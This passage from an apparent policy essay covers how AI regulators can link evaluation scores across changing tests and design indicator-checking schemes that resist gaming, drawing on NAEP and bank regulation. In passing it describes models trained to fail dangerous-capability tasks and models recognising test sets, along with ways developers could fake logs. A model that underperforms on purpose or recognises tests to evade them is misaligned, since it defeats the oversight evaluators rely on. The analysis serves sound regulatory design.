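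The staff then looked for a mistake. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected changes in the test's design but lacked the data to estimate their effect. An outside panel found that pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and answered more background questions (Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*).

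Small differences like these can matter. The National Academies' *Environment for Embedding* estimates that testing fourth-graders three months earlier or later could change a state's average reading score by up to 16 points on NAEP's 500-point scale. In 1998, 16 points separated the states ranked 5th and 31st. At the same rate, a 22-day difference could change a state's average by up to about four points.

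To separate the effect of the test from a real decline, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to samples of pupils in 1988. Testers call this a bridge study. If the samples are equivalent, any difference between their scores comes from the test:

real change = apparent change − effect of the new version

Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores fell by 10 points between 1984 and 1986, and that in 1988 pupils scored 8 points lower on the 1986 version of the test than on the 1984 version. If the new version had the same effect in 1986 as in 1988, it caused 8 points of the drop, and the real decline was 2 points.

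In *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) found a slight decline at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and a full recovery by 1988, as Rothman (1990) reports in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. The apparent drop most likely occurred because pupils had met the old questions in a different context. But the researchers did not fully understand the results, and Zwick (1992) attributes the drop only "in part" to changes in order and context. Jeanne Chall, a reading researcher on the outside panel, maintained that the decline was real and blamed changes in teaching. NAEP left the 1986 results out of its trend reports, and a later official table, *Average student proficiency in reading, by age and selected characteristics of students*, goes straight from 1984 to 1988.

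NAEP has since assumed that any change to a test could matter unless there is evidence that it doesn't. It links its tests by repeating whole blocks of questions and runs a bridge study when it has to change the design. In *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*, Mazzeo and von Davier recommended similar caution for PISA because, in their experience, context effects are rarely predictable.

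For AI agents, the context includes the wording of the instructions, the tools, the time limit and the software that grades the result. A regulator that gives agents more time can raise their task score even if the tasks stay the same.

### Re-running old models

AI evaluators can run a saved copy of an old model on new tasks. The copy hasn't changed, so any difference between its old and new scores comes from the tests or from chance. This check isn't available to schools, which can't give a new test to the pupils of 1984, or to engineers, who can't put a new indicator on a power plant as it was ten years ago.

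Suppose the regulator replaces its dangerous tasks and runs five old models on the new ones.

| Anchor model | Score on old tasks | Score on new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 13 | −7 |
| B | 30 | 19 | −11 |
| C | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| D | 50 | 34 | −16 |
| E | 60 | 41 | −19 |

The simplest link uses the average change. The new tasks lower scores by 13 points on average, so the regulator adds 13 to each new score. But models with high scores lost more points than models with low scores. A straight line that matches both the average and the spread of the two columns fits better:

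new score = 27 + 0.71 × (old score − 40)

Here 40 is the average old score, 27 is the average new score, and 0.71 is the standard deviation of the new scores divided by that of the old scores.

The choice of linking method can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the developer's model scored 52 on the old tasks last year, and its successor scores 37 on the new tasks. The first method converts the 37 to 50 on the old scale, which makes the successor look slightly less dangerous, while the straight line converts it to 54, which makes it look slightly more dangerous. The developer would naturally argue for the first method, so the regulator should choose the method before seeing the results.

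Thresholds need converting too. If a score of 60 on the old tasks triggered stricter safeguards, the equivalent on the new tasks is about 41. A regulator that left the threshold at 60 would unintentionally make its rule much looser.

Old models are also useful as anchors because their developers trained them before the new tasks existed, so the models can't have learned the answers. Running them on the new tasks can also reveal past gaming. If the developer had trained model D to fail the old tasks, D might have scored 35 on them instead of 50. Based on the other four models, a model that scored 35 on the old tasks should score about 23 on the new ones, but D would still score 34. That 11-point gap would be a good reason to investigate D's old score and leave D out of the link.

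This only works if the old models remain available. Companies stop offering old models, and they can change an online model without renaming it. A regulator should therefore require developers to keep exact copies, along with the tools and settings that evaluators used. Very old models may also be too weak to serve as anchors. If one fails all 100 new tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3%, and a much weaker or stronger model could also fail them all.

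### Linking through individual test items

Evaluators can also link two tests through items that appear in both. They use the item response formula introduced earlier, P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates models of different ability. For an item with b = 1 and a = 2, a model with θ = 1 passes 50% of the time, and one with θ = 2 passes 88% of the time. If a were 0.5, the second model would pass 62% of the time.

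The formula accounts for each item's difficulty, so evaluators can compare models that answered different items, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out. But the difficulties must be on the same scale. That scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. When evaluators fit the formula to two tests separately, they usually set the average ability of each group of models to zero, even if the second group is safer.

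Anchor items correct for this:

1. Evaluators put some old items into the new test without changing them.
2. They fit the formula to the results of the new test.
3. For each anchor item, they subtract its new difficulty from its old difficulty.
4. They add the average difference to every ability measured on the new test. If the difficulties are also more or less spread out than before, they rescale them first, much like the straight line above.

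Suppose four anchor items had difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2 on the old test and have −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on the new one. Each appears easier by 0.5 because the new group of models is safer on average. A model with an ability of 1.0 on the new scale therefore has an ability of 1.5 on the old one.

PISA used a simpler version of the formula in which every item has the same discrimination. Mazzeo and von Davier suggested trying more flexible versions like NAEP's, and the AI data support this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal discrimination on all eight of their safety benchmarks, and found that item discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each one.

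Estimating the extra numbers is difficult with few models. In a test that split the models into two halves, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. A regulator should therefore link old and new measures through many items rather than a few that look unusually good.

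Links are also imprecise near the top of a test. On one benchmark with 1,000 questions, Spagliardi and colleagues found that models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 could differ by nearly five units of ability. A model scoring 0.999 has failed only one question, so changing a single answer could shift its estimated ability a lot.

### Whether the anchors cover the whole subject

Anchors should represent everything the test measures. The National Academies give an example from Iowa, whose schools added a separate test of calculation to their mathematics tests in 1978. Eighth-graders' scores excluding calculation rose until the early 1990s and then stayed about level, while scores including it fell steadily from a peak in 1991. If the only anchors had been questions about concepts and problem-solving, the linked scores would not have shown the decline.

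The same could happen with dangerous tasks. If all the anchors involve hacking, and new models improve mainly at deceiving their overseers, the link can't correctly separate changes in task difficulty from changes in model capability. NAEP deals with this partly by using many more repeated questions than PISA did. Anchors should also be fairly independent of one another, since ten tasks set in the same simulated company may all become easier for the same reason.

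### Three AI measures that changed in 2026

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into a single score, its Intelligence Index. In June 2026, the company upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In August it upgraded the AI models that grade the answers, which raised scores slightly even though the tested models had not changed. In early September it dropped a saturated science test, added two new tests and gave more weight to private test sets to prevent gaming. It released version 4.3 within days and has since moved to version 5.0.1.

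OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3. The model had not become worse. If Astra were the only anchor, a regulator would subtract 8 points from every old score. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, scored 63 on version 4.1.1, so it should score 55 on version 4.3. A proportional link gives almost the same answer:

63 × 53/61 = 54.7

But the highest score in the table that Artificial Analysis published for version 4.3 was 53. Opus 5 therefore scored at most 53, and both links overestimate its score by about 2 points or more. Rounding to whole numbers could explain part of the gap.

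Opus 5 was ahead of Astra on the old version but is no longer ahead on the new one, so no sensible conversion between the two versions' scores can be exactly right for both models. Opus 5 may be weaker on the new kinds of task, or its results on public tests may have overstated its ability. A regulator can't tell which from the total scores and would have to compare the models test by test.

Adding Opus 5 as a second anchor wouldn't fix the link, because the two anchors are too close together to determine the slope. A line through them would be flat or slope downwards, which would mean that better models score no higher on the new version. According to Willison (2026), four other models, including Qwen 3.8 27B and GLM-5.2, scored 52 or 53 on version 4.1.1 in August. Their scores on version 4.3 would show whether weaker models lost as many points as Astra did.

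Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of AI models, warns that scores from different versions of the index can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. His software checks the index version before it updates a score. A regulator should publish the version beside every value. Ulurmak and Kurban go further and call for long-term panels with the version locked.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR fits a curve like the item response formula, using this human time as the measure of difficulty. Because a minute means the same on any set of tasks, METR depends less on repeated tasks than a school test does, but errors in the estimated human times become errors in the scale.

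METR moved to a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. In March it corrected its analysis, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. If time horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals nearly six weeks of progress. Anyone who mixes values from before and after the correction could see a decline that never happened. For example, suppose the correction cuts one model's horizon from 300 minutes to 240, and its successor's corrected horizon is 10% longer, at 264 minutes. Comparing 264 with the uncorrected 300 would make the horizon appear to have fallen by 12%.

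The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Each benchmark has an estimated difficulty and slope, and each model has an estimated capability. No model has to take every benchmark, because results from models that took both an old and a new one place the two on the same scale. Epoch can therefore add hard benchmarks as older ones saturate.

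However, new results can change the estimates for old models. OpenAI's o1 has a value of 142.3 in one of Epoch's tables and 142.7 in a later one. The difference is small, but a regulator that used such an index would need to archive every edition so that people could check past decisions. The method also can't detect gaming by itself. If developers train on several popular benchmarks, the formula counts the higher scores as greater capability.

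### Indicators that describe a company

Re-running old models doesn't help with halt time, the monitoring share or overdue findings. These describe the developer's staff and procedures, and nobody can re-test those as they were last year. The regulator can still link the old and new measures by using both for a while.

Suppose the regulator adopts a broader definition of "unauthorised" action. The developer's logs for the past year contain 80 incidents in 10 million agent-hours under the old definition and 100 under the new one. The new definition raises the incident rate by a factor of 1.25, from 8 to 10 per million agent-hours. If next year's rate is 9 under the new definition, the rate has fallen by 10%, even though 9 is higher than the 8 originally published.

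This requires logs that include events the old definition ignored, so the developer has to keep its raw data, not just its list of confirmed incidents. It also assumes the ratio stays at 1.25. If agents start taking more of the actions that only the new definition covers, the regulator can no longer convert between the two rates and should compare only rates under the new definition.

For halt time, the regulator could run old and new drills in the same months, in random order. If it held all the old drills in spring and all the new ones in autumn, it could mistake better staffing in autumn for an easier drill.

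### How linking errors add up

Every link contains some error. If each link has a standard error of s points and the errors are independent, a chain of n links has a standard error of

s × √n

With s = 2, the combined error over five links is 2 × √5, or about 4.5 points. If the errors all go in the same direction, they add up much faster.

| Links in the chain | Independent errors | Errors all in the same direction |
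|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 20 |

After five independent links, the 95% confidence interval is about 9 points either way. A regulator that reported an 8-point improvement over the whole period couldn't be confident that anything had improved. Five links can accumulate quickly. Artificial Analysis, for example, changed its index four times between June and early September.

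Using more anchors reduces the error of each link. If the change in score varies between anchors with a standard deviation of v, the average over k independent anchors has a standard error of v/√k. With v = 4.6, five anchors give an error of 2.1 points and twenty give 1.0.

Re-running old models can shorten the chain. If the regulator runs models from year 1 on the tasks of year 6, it needs one link instead of five. It can also run every saved model on the newest tasks and publish a new trend, which requires no conversion. This works until the oldest models fail nearly all the new tasks. The regulator then needs models of intermediate ability to link the oldest results to the newest.

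### Anchors wear out

Anchor items preserve a trend only while they stay in use, but the longer a regulator keeps them, the more likely developers are to train on them. The regulator may then be measuring how well developers know the anchors.

Leaked anchors can distort every developer's scores. In the earlier example, four anchor items each appeared 0.5 easier on the new test. Suppose one has leaked and many models have trained on it, so it appears 2.5 easier. The average difference rises from 0.5 to 1.0, and the regulator adds 1.0 to every model's ability. All models then look 0.5 safer than they are, including those that never saw the leaked item. Using the median difference would keep the correction at 0.5. But if all four items leaked and became easier by the same amount, their differences would still match, and comparing them would not reveal the leak.

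This also makes leaked anchors different from random linking errors. If developers learn the anchors a little better each year, the error in every link makes systems look safer than they are, as in the last column of the table above.

NAEP has faced the same conflict. In the 1970s, pupils scored higher on questions that NAEP had released to the public, according to Stedman's *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment* (2009). Stedman observes that the more publicity NAEP gets, the worse it may become at measuring trends.

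| Way to protect the trend | Advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Secret anchor items | Developers can't train on them | One leak can spoil them for everyone |
| Several sets of anchors | A leaked set stands out from the others | More items to write and run |
| Overlapping years | Evaluators measure the change of test directly | Double testing and slower replacement |
| Old models as anchors | The items can all be new | Works only for tests of models |
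| A separate trend test without consequences | Developers gain little by gaming it | It becomes outdated |

Anchors are hardest to keep secret when several regulators share them. The National Academies make this point about American states, some of which publish their tests every year. If even one state releases the shared questions, every state that uses them has to replace them. AI regulators in different countries would need the same disclosure rules, and would need to run the anchors on computers that developers can't monitor.

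Several sets of anchors make a leak easier to detect. Mazzeo and von Davier consider a trend stable if different sets of suitable items give about the same result. Suppose the regulator has three secret sets of 400 dangerous tasks each, and in a year the developer's score falls by 4 points on one set, 5 on another and 18 on the third. Each change has a standard error of at most about 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point fall. The average fall is 9 points with the third set and 4.5 without it, so half of the apparent progress depends on that set. The regulator should exclude the third set until it finds the cause. This check misses a model that recognises all three sets as tests.

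Overlapping years are useful even without gaming. After the reading anomaly, the researchers advised NAEP to use new items for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. In the replacement schedule described earlier, each indicator lasts four years, so it normally supports three yearly comparisons. Following this advice would leave only two. But nine of the twelve indicators carry over each year, so the schedule already has substantial overlap.

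NAEP eventually split into a main test, which changes with the curriculum, and a long-term trend test, which kept its frameworks from the 1980s. The trend test attracted less attention, which may have protected it, but parts of it became outdated. Stedman notes that its science questions needed an overhaul because the assessment had begun before DNA testing and the Hubble Space Telescope. NAEP dropped science and writing from the trend test, and its governing board considered ending the test altogether. AI changes faster than school science, so a fixed set of tasks would probably become outdated much sooner.

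For tests of AI models, old models seem the best main anchor because they let the regulator replace every task. The regulator could then use a few secret sets of anchor items to check the link, for instance if a company no longer has an exact copy of an old model. For indicators that describe a company, the regulator has to rely on overlapping years and raw logs.

The regulator should sometimes give up the old trend. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) argues that keeping an outdated definition can hide real progress that a new trend would reveal. It can also hide new dangers. If early tests of loss of control covered only single agents, no link could turn their scores into a measure of what thousands of agents do together. The regulator should then end the old series, explain why, and start a new one without joining the two on a chart.

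## Comparing four schemes on one example

Suppose the regulator has chosen its six indicators and now has to decide how many to check and when to tell the hypothetical developer which ones count. It could publish one indicator and check only that one, publish two and check both, check all six every time, or draw two of the six after the developer has acted. The developer has to pass every check.

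The comparison uses four assumptions, which are round numbers and not estimates:

- A false pass is worth 50 to the developer.
- Gaming one indicator costs 10.
- An indicator that the developer hasn't gamed reads truthfully, and the developer fails it.
- The developer pays no penalty if someone catches it.

| Scheme | Indicators checked | Cost of a certain pass | Gain from gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
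| One published | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Two published | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| All six | 6 | 60 | −10 |
| Two drawn from six | 2 | 60 | −10 |

Gaming fewer than six indicators and hoping for a lucky draw also costs more than it returns on average. Gaming four, for example, costs 40 and returns 20 on average.

As the earlier formula implies for equal costs, the draw deters gaming as well as the full check does, with a third of the measurements. It also takes no more checking than two published indicators. Those two schemes differ only in when the developer learns which pair counts, and this turns a gain of 30 from gaming into a loss of 10. The draw and the full check both deter gaming as long as a false pass is worth less than 60. The limit is 20 with two published indicators and 10 with one.

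### One method that fakes several indicators

The assumption that each indicator has a separate gaming cost is probably the least realistic of the four, since one method of manipulation can affect several indicators. Suppose the developer can game the four indicators that come from its own records for a total of 15 by keeping records selectively, and the other two for 20 by tuning the model to the tests. Gaming all six then costs 35, and the developer gains 15 under both larger schemes. Under the draw, it gains 5 from selective record-keeping alone.

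The whole change comes from the records, because the two test indicators would have cost 20 to game anyway.

With the outside drill team and customer reports described earlier, selective record-keeping would game only two of the six indicators. If it still costs 15 and the other four indicators cost 10 each to game, gaming all six costs 55. The developer then loses 5 by gaming them under either of the larger schemes.

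### Higher stakes and penalties

If each indicator again costs 10 to game separately, but a false pass is worth 100, gaming all six costs 60 and yields a net gain of 40. The gain is the same whether the regulator checks all six or draws two, so neither scheme deters gaming.

Since a developer that has gamed all six never fails the check, a penalty works only if the regulator has some other way to expose gaming, such as an audit or a tip from an employee. Let q be the chance of exposure, B the value of a false pass and K the cost of gaming all six. If an exposed developer loses its pass and also pays a penalty F, gaming doesn't pay when

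F > ((1 − q) × B − K) / q

| Chance of exposure | Penalty needed if B = 100 and K = 60 | Penalty needed if B = 50 and K = 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 100 |
| 20% | 100 | 25 |
| 30% | 33 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |

Raising the chance of exposure from 10% to 20% cuts the necessary penalty by at least two thirds. That matters because regulators may be unable to impose very large fines. If one unit in the example is $1 million, the penalty in the top row is up to $300 million, or 300 times SB-53's maximum fine for one violation. Delaying the developer's next release might be a large enough penalty.

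The draw saves money when the cost of faking deters the developer, but much less when the risk of exposure does. Suppose an audit has a 10% chance of exposing each faked indicator it examines. Auditing two indicators exposes the developer 19% of the time, and auditing all six does so 47% of the time. If a false pass is worth 100, the draw needs a penalty of about 111 to deter faking, while the full check needs none. The regulator could raise the draw's exposure rate to 47% by examining three independent samples of records for each drawn indicator, but that would take as much auditing as the full check.

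### A developer with only a few faults

The example has also assumed that the developer would fail all six indicators if it reported them honestly. A developer that would fail only one or two has much less to fake. The table uses the original values of 50 and 10 again, and shows how much the developer gains by gaming the indicators it would fail instead of reporting them honestly.

| Indicators truly failing | Gain from gaming, all six checked | Honest chance of passing, two drawn | Gain from gaming, two drawn |
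|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 67% | 7 |
| 2 | 30 | 40% | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 20% | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 7% | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | −10 | 0% | −10 |

Neither scheme deters a developer with one to four faults. This is a serious weakness, because a developer with one hidden fault is probably more common than one that fails everything. One fault can also be enough to cause an accident if it means nobody can halt an agent.

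The draw makes gaming less tempting because a developer with one fault already passes two times in three without gaming, so it has less to gain by cheating. If audits expose gaming 20% of the time, gaming brings no average gain under the draw, even without a penalty, while the full check needs a penalty of up to 150 to remove the gain. A regulator that uses the draw gets more honest reports but lets more faulty developers through. If an indicator's failure would be dangerous on its own, the regulator should check that indicator every time.

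### What thinner data does to the trend

When the regulator draws two of six indicators each period, it sees each one in a third of periods on average. With a third as many readings, the standard error of an indicator's mean is √3, or about 1.7, times as large.

Suppose quarterly readings of halt time vary randomly with a standard deviation of 6 seconds. Over three years, the full check gives twelve readings, and their average has a standard error of 1.7 seconds. The draw would typically give four readings and a standard error of 3 seconds, so the regulator would need nine years to match the full check's precision.

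The readings also come at irregular intervals. In a year of quarterly draws, an indicator has a 59% chance of being drawn at most once, so the regulator often can't measure a change within the year. If an indicator suddenly gets worse, the draw takes three quarters on average to pick it, whereas a full check would include it in the next quarter. Whenever the regulator replaces an indicator, linking error adds to the uncertainty.

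Working through three pairs in random order would even out the readings, but the last pair would be predictable, and gaming it would again gain 30.

Checking the same indicator every quarter and drawing a second from the other five works better. Gaming still loses 10, and the fixed indicator has a complete series. Each of the other five is drawn only once every five quarters on average, so their standard errors are about 2.2 times as large as under a full check. The earlier option of collecting all six values and verifying only the drawn ones keeps every series complete but leaves most values unverified.

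### The argument for simple rules

Some economists would object to the whole approach. In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) of the Bank of England argued that regulators had responded to a complex financial system with rules that were too complex to work. A dog catches a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant. They thought regulators who can't calculate the odds of a crisis should likewise rely on a few robust rules.

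They supported this with data on about 100 large banks, 37 of which failed or needed government help in the financial crisis. Before the crisis, those 37 had leverage ratios that were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than those of the other banks. The more elaborate risk-weighted capital ratios did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Haldane and Madouros also tried to predict failures among about 8,500 mostly small US banks, using five measures: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. They estimated a model combining all five on random samples of banks and tested it on other banks. With samples of 100, the model did worse than each measure alone, and worse than treating every bank as equally risky. With samples of 1,000, it still did worse than liquidity alone.

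Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, explain such results by splitting the error of a prediction into three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

A simple rule has more bias because it ignores information. A complex model has less bias but more variance, because its estimates depend heavily on which cases happened to be in the sample. When data are scarce, the extra variance can outweigh the reduction in bias.

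An AI regulator with a dozen developers has much less data than a bank regulator, which is a strong argument against a risk score whose weights come from past incidents. The argument is weaker against requiring every checked indicator to pass, or against a draw, because neither needs estimated weights. But the regulator still has to set six thresholds from little evidence, and the chance of setting at least one badly rises with the number of thresholds.

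Simple rules can also use several indicators. Haldane and Madouros mention that an unweighted count of a few warning signs would have predicted over 90% of past avalanche accidents. Aikman and colleagues predicted bank failures with a short decision tree of yes-or-no questions about different indicators. The tree performed about as well as a standard statistical model that used more information.

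The evidence on US banks may also show gaming. Among the 8,500 banks, the risk-weighted ratio significantly predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that complex measures may work better for simple banks, or that the leverage rule these banks already had to meet may have pushed them towards riskier assets. They accept that a leverage ratio used alone would encourage banks to take such risks. Although they argue for simplicity, they recommend using both ratios, on a more equal footing.

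Unpredictability doesn't have to be complicated either. From 1869, US regulators set surprise dates for national banks' reports, to stop the banks from improving their accounts just for reporting day. As late as 1930, a typical report had only about 80 entries.

### Why schemes grow

A scheme that starts small may grow. The international capital rules for banks were 30 pages long in 1988, 347 in 2004 and 616 in 2010. De Gregorio (2012), commenting on the speech, agreed that simpler rules lead to less defensive behaviour, but pointed out that nobody had clearly explained why the rules became so complex.

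Gai, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Regulatory complexity and the quest for robust regulation*, suggest some reasons why regulation becomes complex. After a crisis, regulators tend to fix one problem at a time. Companies may also favour complex rules that fit their own circumstances or leave them knowing more than the regulator. An AI regulator could resist this by requiring anyone who proposes a seventh indicator to name one of the existing six to drop.

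Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2018) identify a different problem in *Strengthening and Streamlining Bank Capital Regulation*. Large US banks had to meet at least ten separate capital requirements. Different requirements limited different banks, so two banks could face different costs for the same activity. The economists recommend a single requirement wherever possible but don't object to separate requirements for different things, such as capital and liquid assets. By this reasoning, a regulator should combine two suites of dangerous tasks into one score, but can keep separate requirements for the monitoring share and halt time.

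Greenwood and colleagues also argue that the best response to gaming is to let regulators respond after seeing how companies behave, because companies will game any new rule too. Ederer and colleagues cite legal scholars who similarly argue that deliberately vague standards can reduce gaming of tax rules. For AI, this could mean letting the regulator demand extra tests whenever a result looks suspicious. That would deal with methods of gaming that nobody had predicted. But the regulator should have to publish its reasons, or developers couldn't tell a justified demand from an arbitrary one.

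Nobody knows exactly how developers would respond to six requirements at once. Haldane (2015), in *Multi-polar regulation*, called the combined effects of several rules on banks "complex and interconnected" and largely unexplored. The best approach is probably to introduce the indicators a few at a time and watch how developers respond to each addition.

### Who bears the cost

British banks' regulatory returns had around 150 entries in 1974 and more than 7,500 by 2012. Haldane and Madouros cite a McKinsey estimate that the 2010 international rules would require up to 200 full-time staff at a midsize European bank. AI developers' costs could be quite different, but Gai and colleagues' point that much of the cost of compliance is fixed probably applies to them too. If logging, drills and reports cost every developer $2 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company earning $20 million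 and 0.01% for one earning $20 billion.

The draw cuts the evaluators' checking by two thirds, but it doesn't help small developers much because every developer still has to keep records for all six indicators. Evaluators also still have to work out how people could game each measure, as Manheim points out. With the eight manipulation routes identified for the invented developer, six indicators require 48 separate judgments about whether a route affects an indicator. Twelve indicators would require at least 96, even if the regulator checked only two in each round.

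Gai and colleagues recommend keeping the burden proportionate to the problem. Two published indicators deter gaming when a false pass is worth less than 20, so they may be enough for a developer whose agents have little access to sensitive systems. The regulator should base this exemption on the agents' access, not the company's revenue. A small company's agents can do great harm, and a start-up that depends on one release may value a false pass more than a large company does.

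A complex scheme can also blur responsibility. Suppose the developer in the example passes a draw that doesn't include halt time, and a month later its staff take hours to stop an agent that is damaging a customer's systems. The developer could defend itself by citing its pass, and the regulator by saying that the draw never checked halt time. Gai and colleagues warn that when many rules interact, outsiders find it hard to judge whether the regulator acted properly.

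Part of this is easy to fix. The developer can sign for all six values every time, and the rules can state that a pass doesn't excuse a fault in an indicator the regulator did not draw. One named official can be responsible for the whole set. It is harder to stop officials from concentrating on the indicators and missing a danger that none of them covers. Haldane and Madouros believe this happened before the financial crisis, when supervisors had many small risks to monitor. They recommend fewer, more experienced supervisors, but AI agents are so new that few people have such experience.

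### Limiting the incentive or not measuring

The regulator can also make a false pass worth less, rather than making gaming harder. Manheim recommends limited incentives for this reason, but warns that they may not remove the pressure to cheat. In the example, wider access for the agents is worth 100, and the developer comes out 40 ahead by gaming the indicators. If the regulator grants the access in two stages worth 50 each, and the developer has to game all six indicators again for the second stage, the developer loses 10 at each stage by gaming.

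This fails if the developer has to pay for gaming only once. A model that has learned to recognise tests may recognise them at both stages, and altered logging software keeps producing false records. If spending 60 once is enough to pass both stages, the developer still gains 40. The regulator should therefore use new test material and new data sources at the second stage.

Manheim also argues that people should not use a metric at all when the harm from distorted incentives exceeds the benefit. They can still collect the figures as feedback. He compares this to hearing a noise in a car engine, which gives the driver a reason to investigate even though it doesn't show what is wrong. If no decision depended on the monitoring share, the invented developer would have no reason to spend 10 on falsifying it, and the regulator could use it to decide where to send inspectors.

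However, an indicator meant only for feedback can later be used to judge performance. British schools introduced a reading check to identify young children who needed help, and the results soon became a way of judging teachers and schools. A developer that expects a similar change may start gaming an indicator before anything depends on it. Inspections can also burden developers, which gives them at least a small incentive to look good.

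Without indicators, the regulator also needs another basis for deciding what the agents may do, such as a flat prohibition. Haldane and Madouros argue that prohibitions are more robust to mistakes than finely calibrated rules, and cite the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking in 37 pages. An AI regulator could similarly ban agents from certain critical systems regardless of their scores, so developers would gain nothing there by gaming an indicator. But the ban would also keep out safe and useful agents, and someone would still have to check that developers obeyed it.

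The right choice depends mainly on how much a false pass is worth, how many indicators one method can fake, and what the regulator has the resources to check.

| Circumstance | Suitable scheme |
|---|---|
| A false pass is worth little | One or two published indicators |
| There are few developers, and missing any fault is dangerous | All six every time, with audits and penalties |
| Checking is expensive, and each indicator is about equally hard to fake | Two drawn from six |
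| One indicator is much harder to fake or much more important | That one every time, and another by draw |
| The long-term trend matters most | Collect all six and draw which to verify |
| One method can fake most of the set | Outside data first, then a draw or a full check |
| A false pass is worth more than it costs to fake everything | Access in stages, with a real chance of exposure and a large penalty |
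| Nobody knows how the indicators relate to the harm | Indicators as feedback only, with fixed limits on what agents may do |
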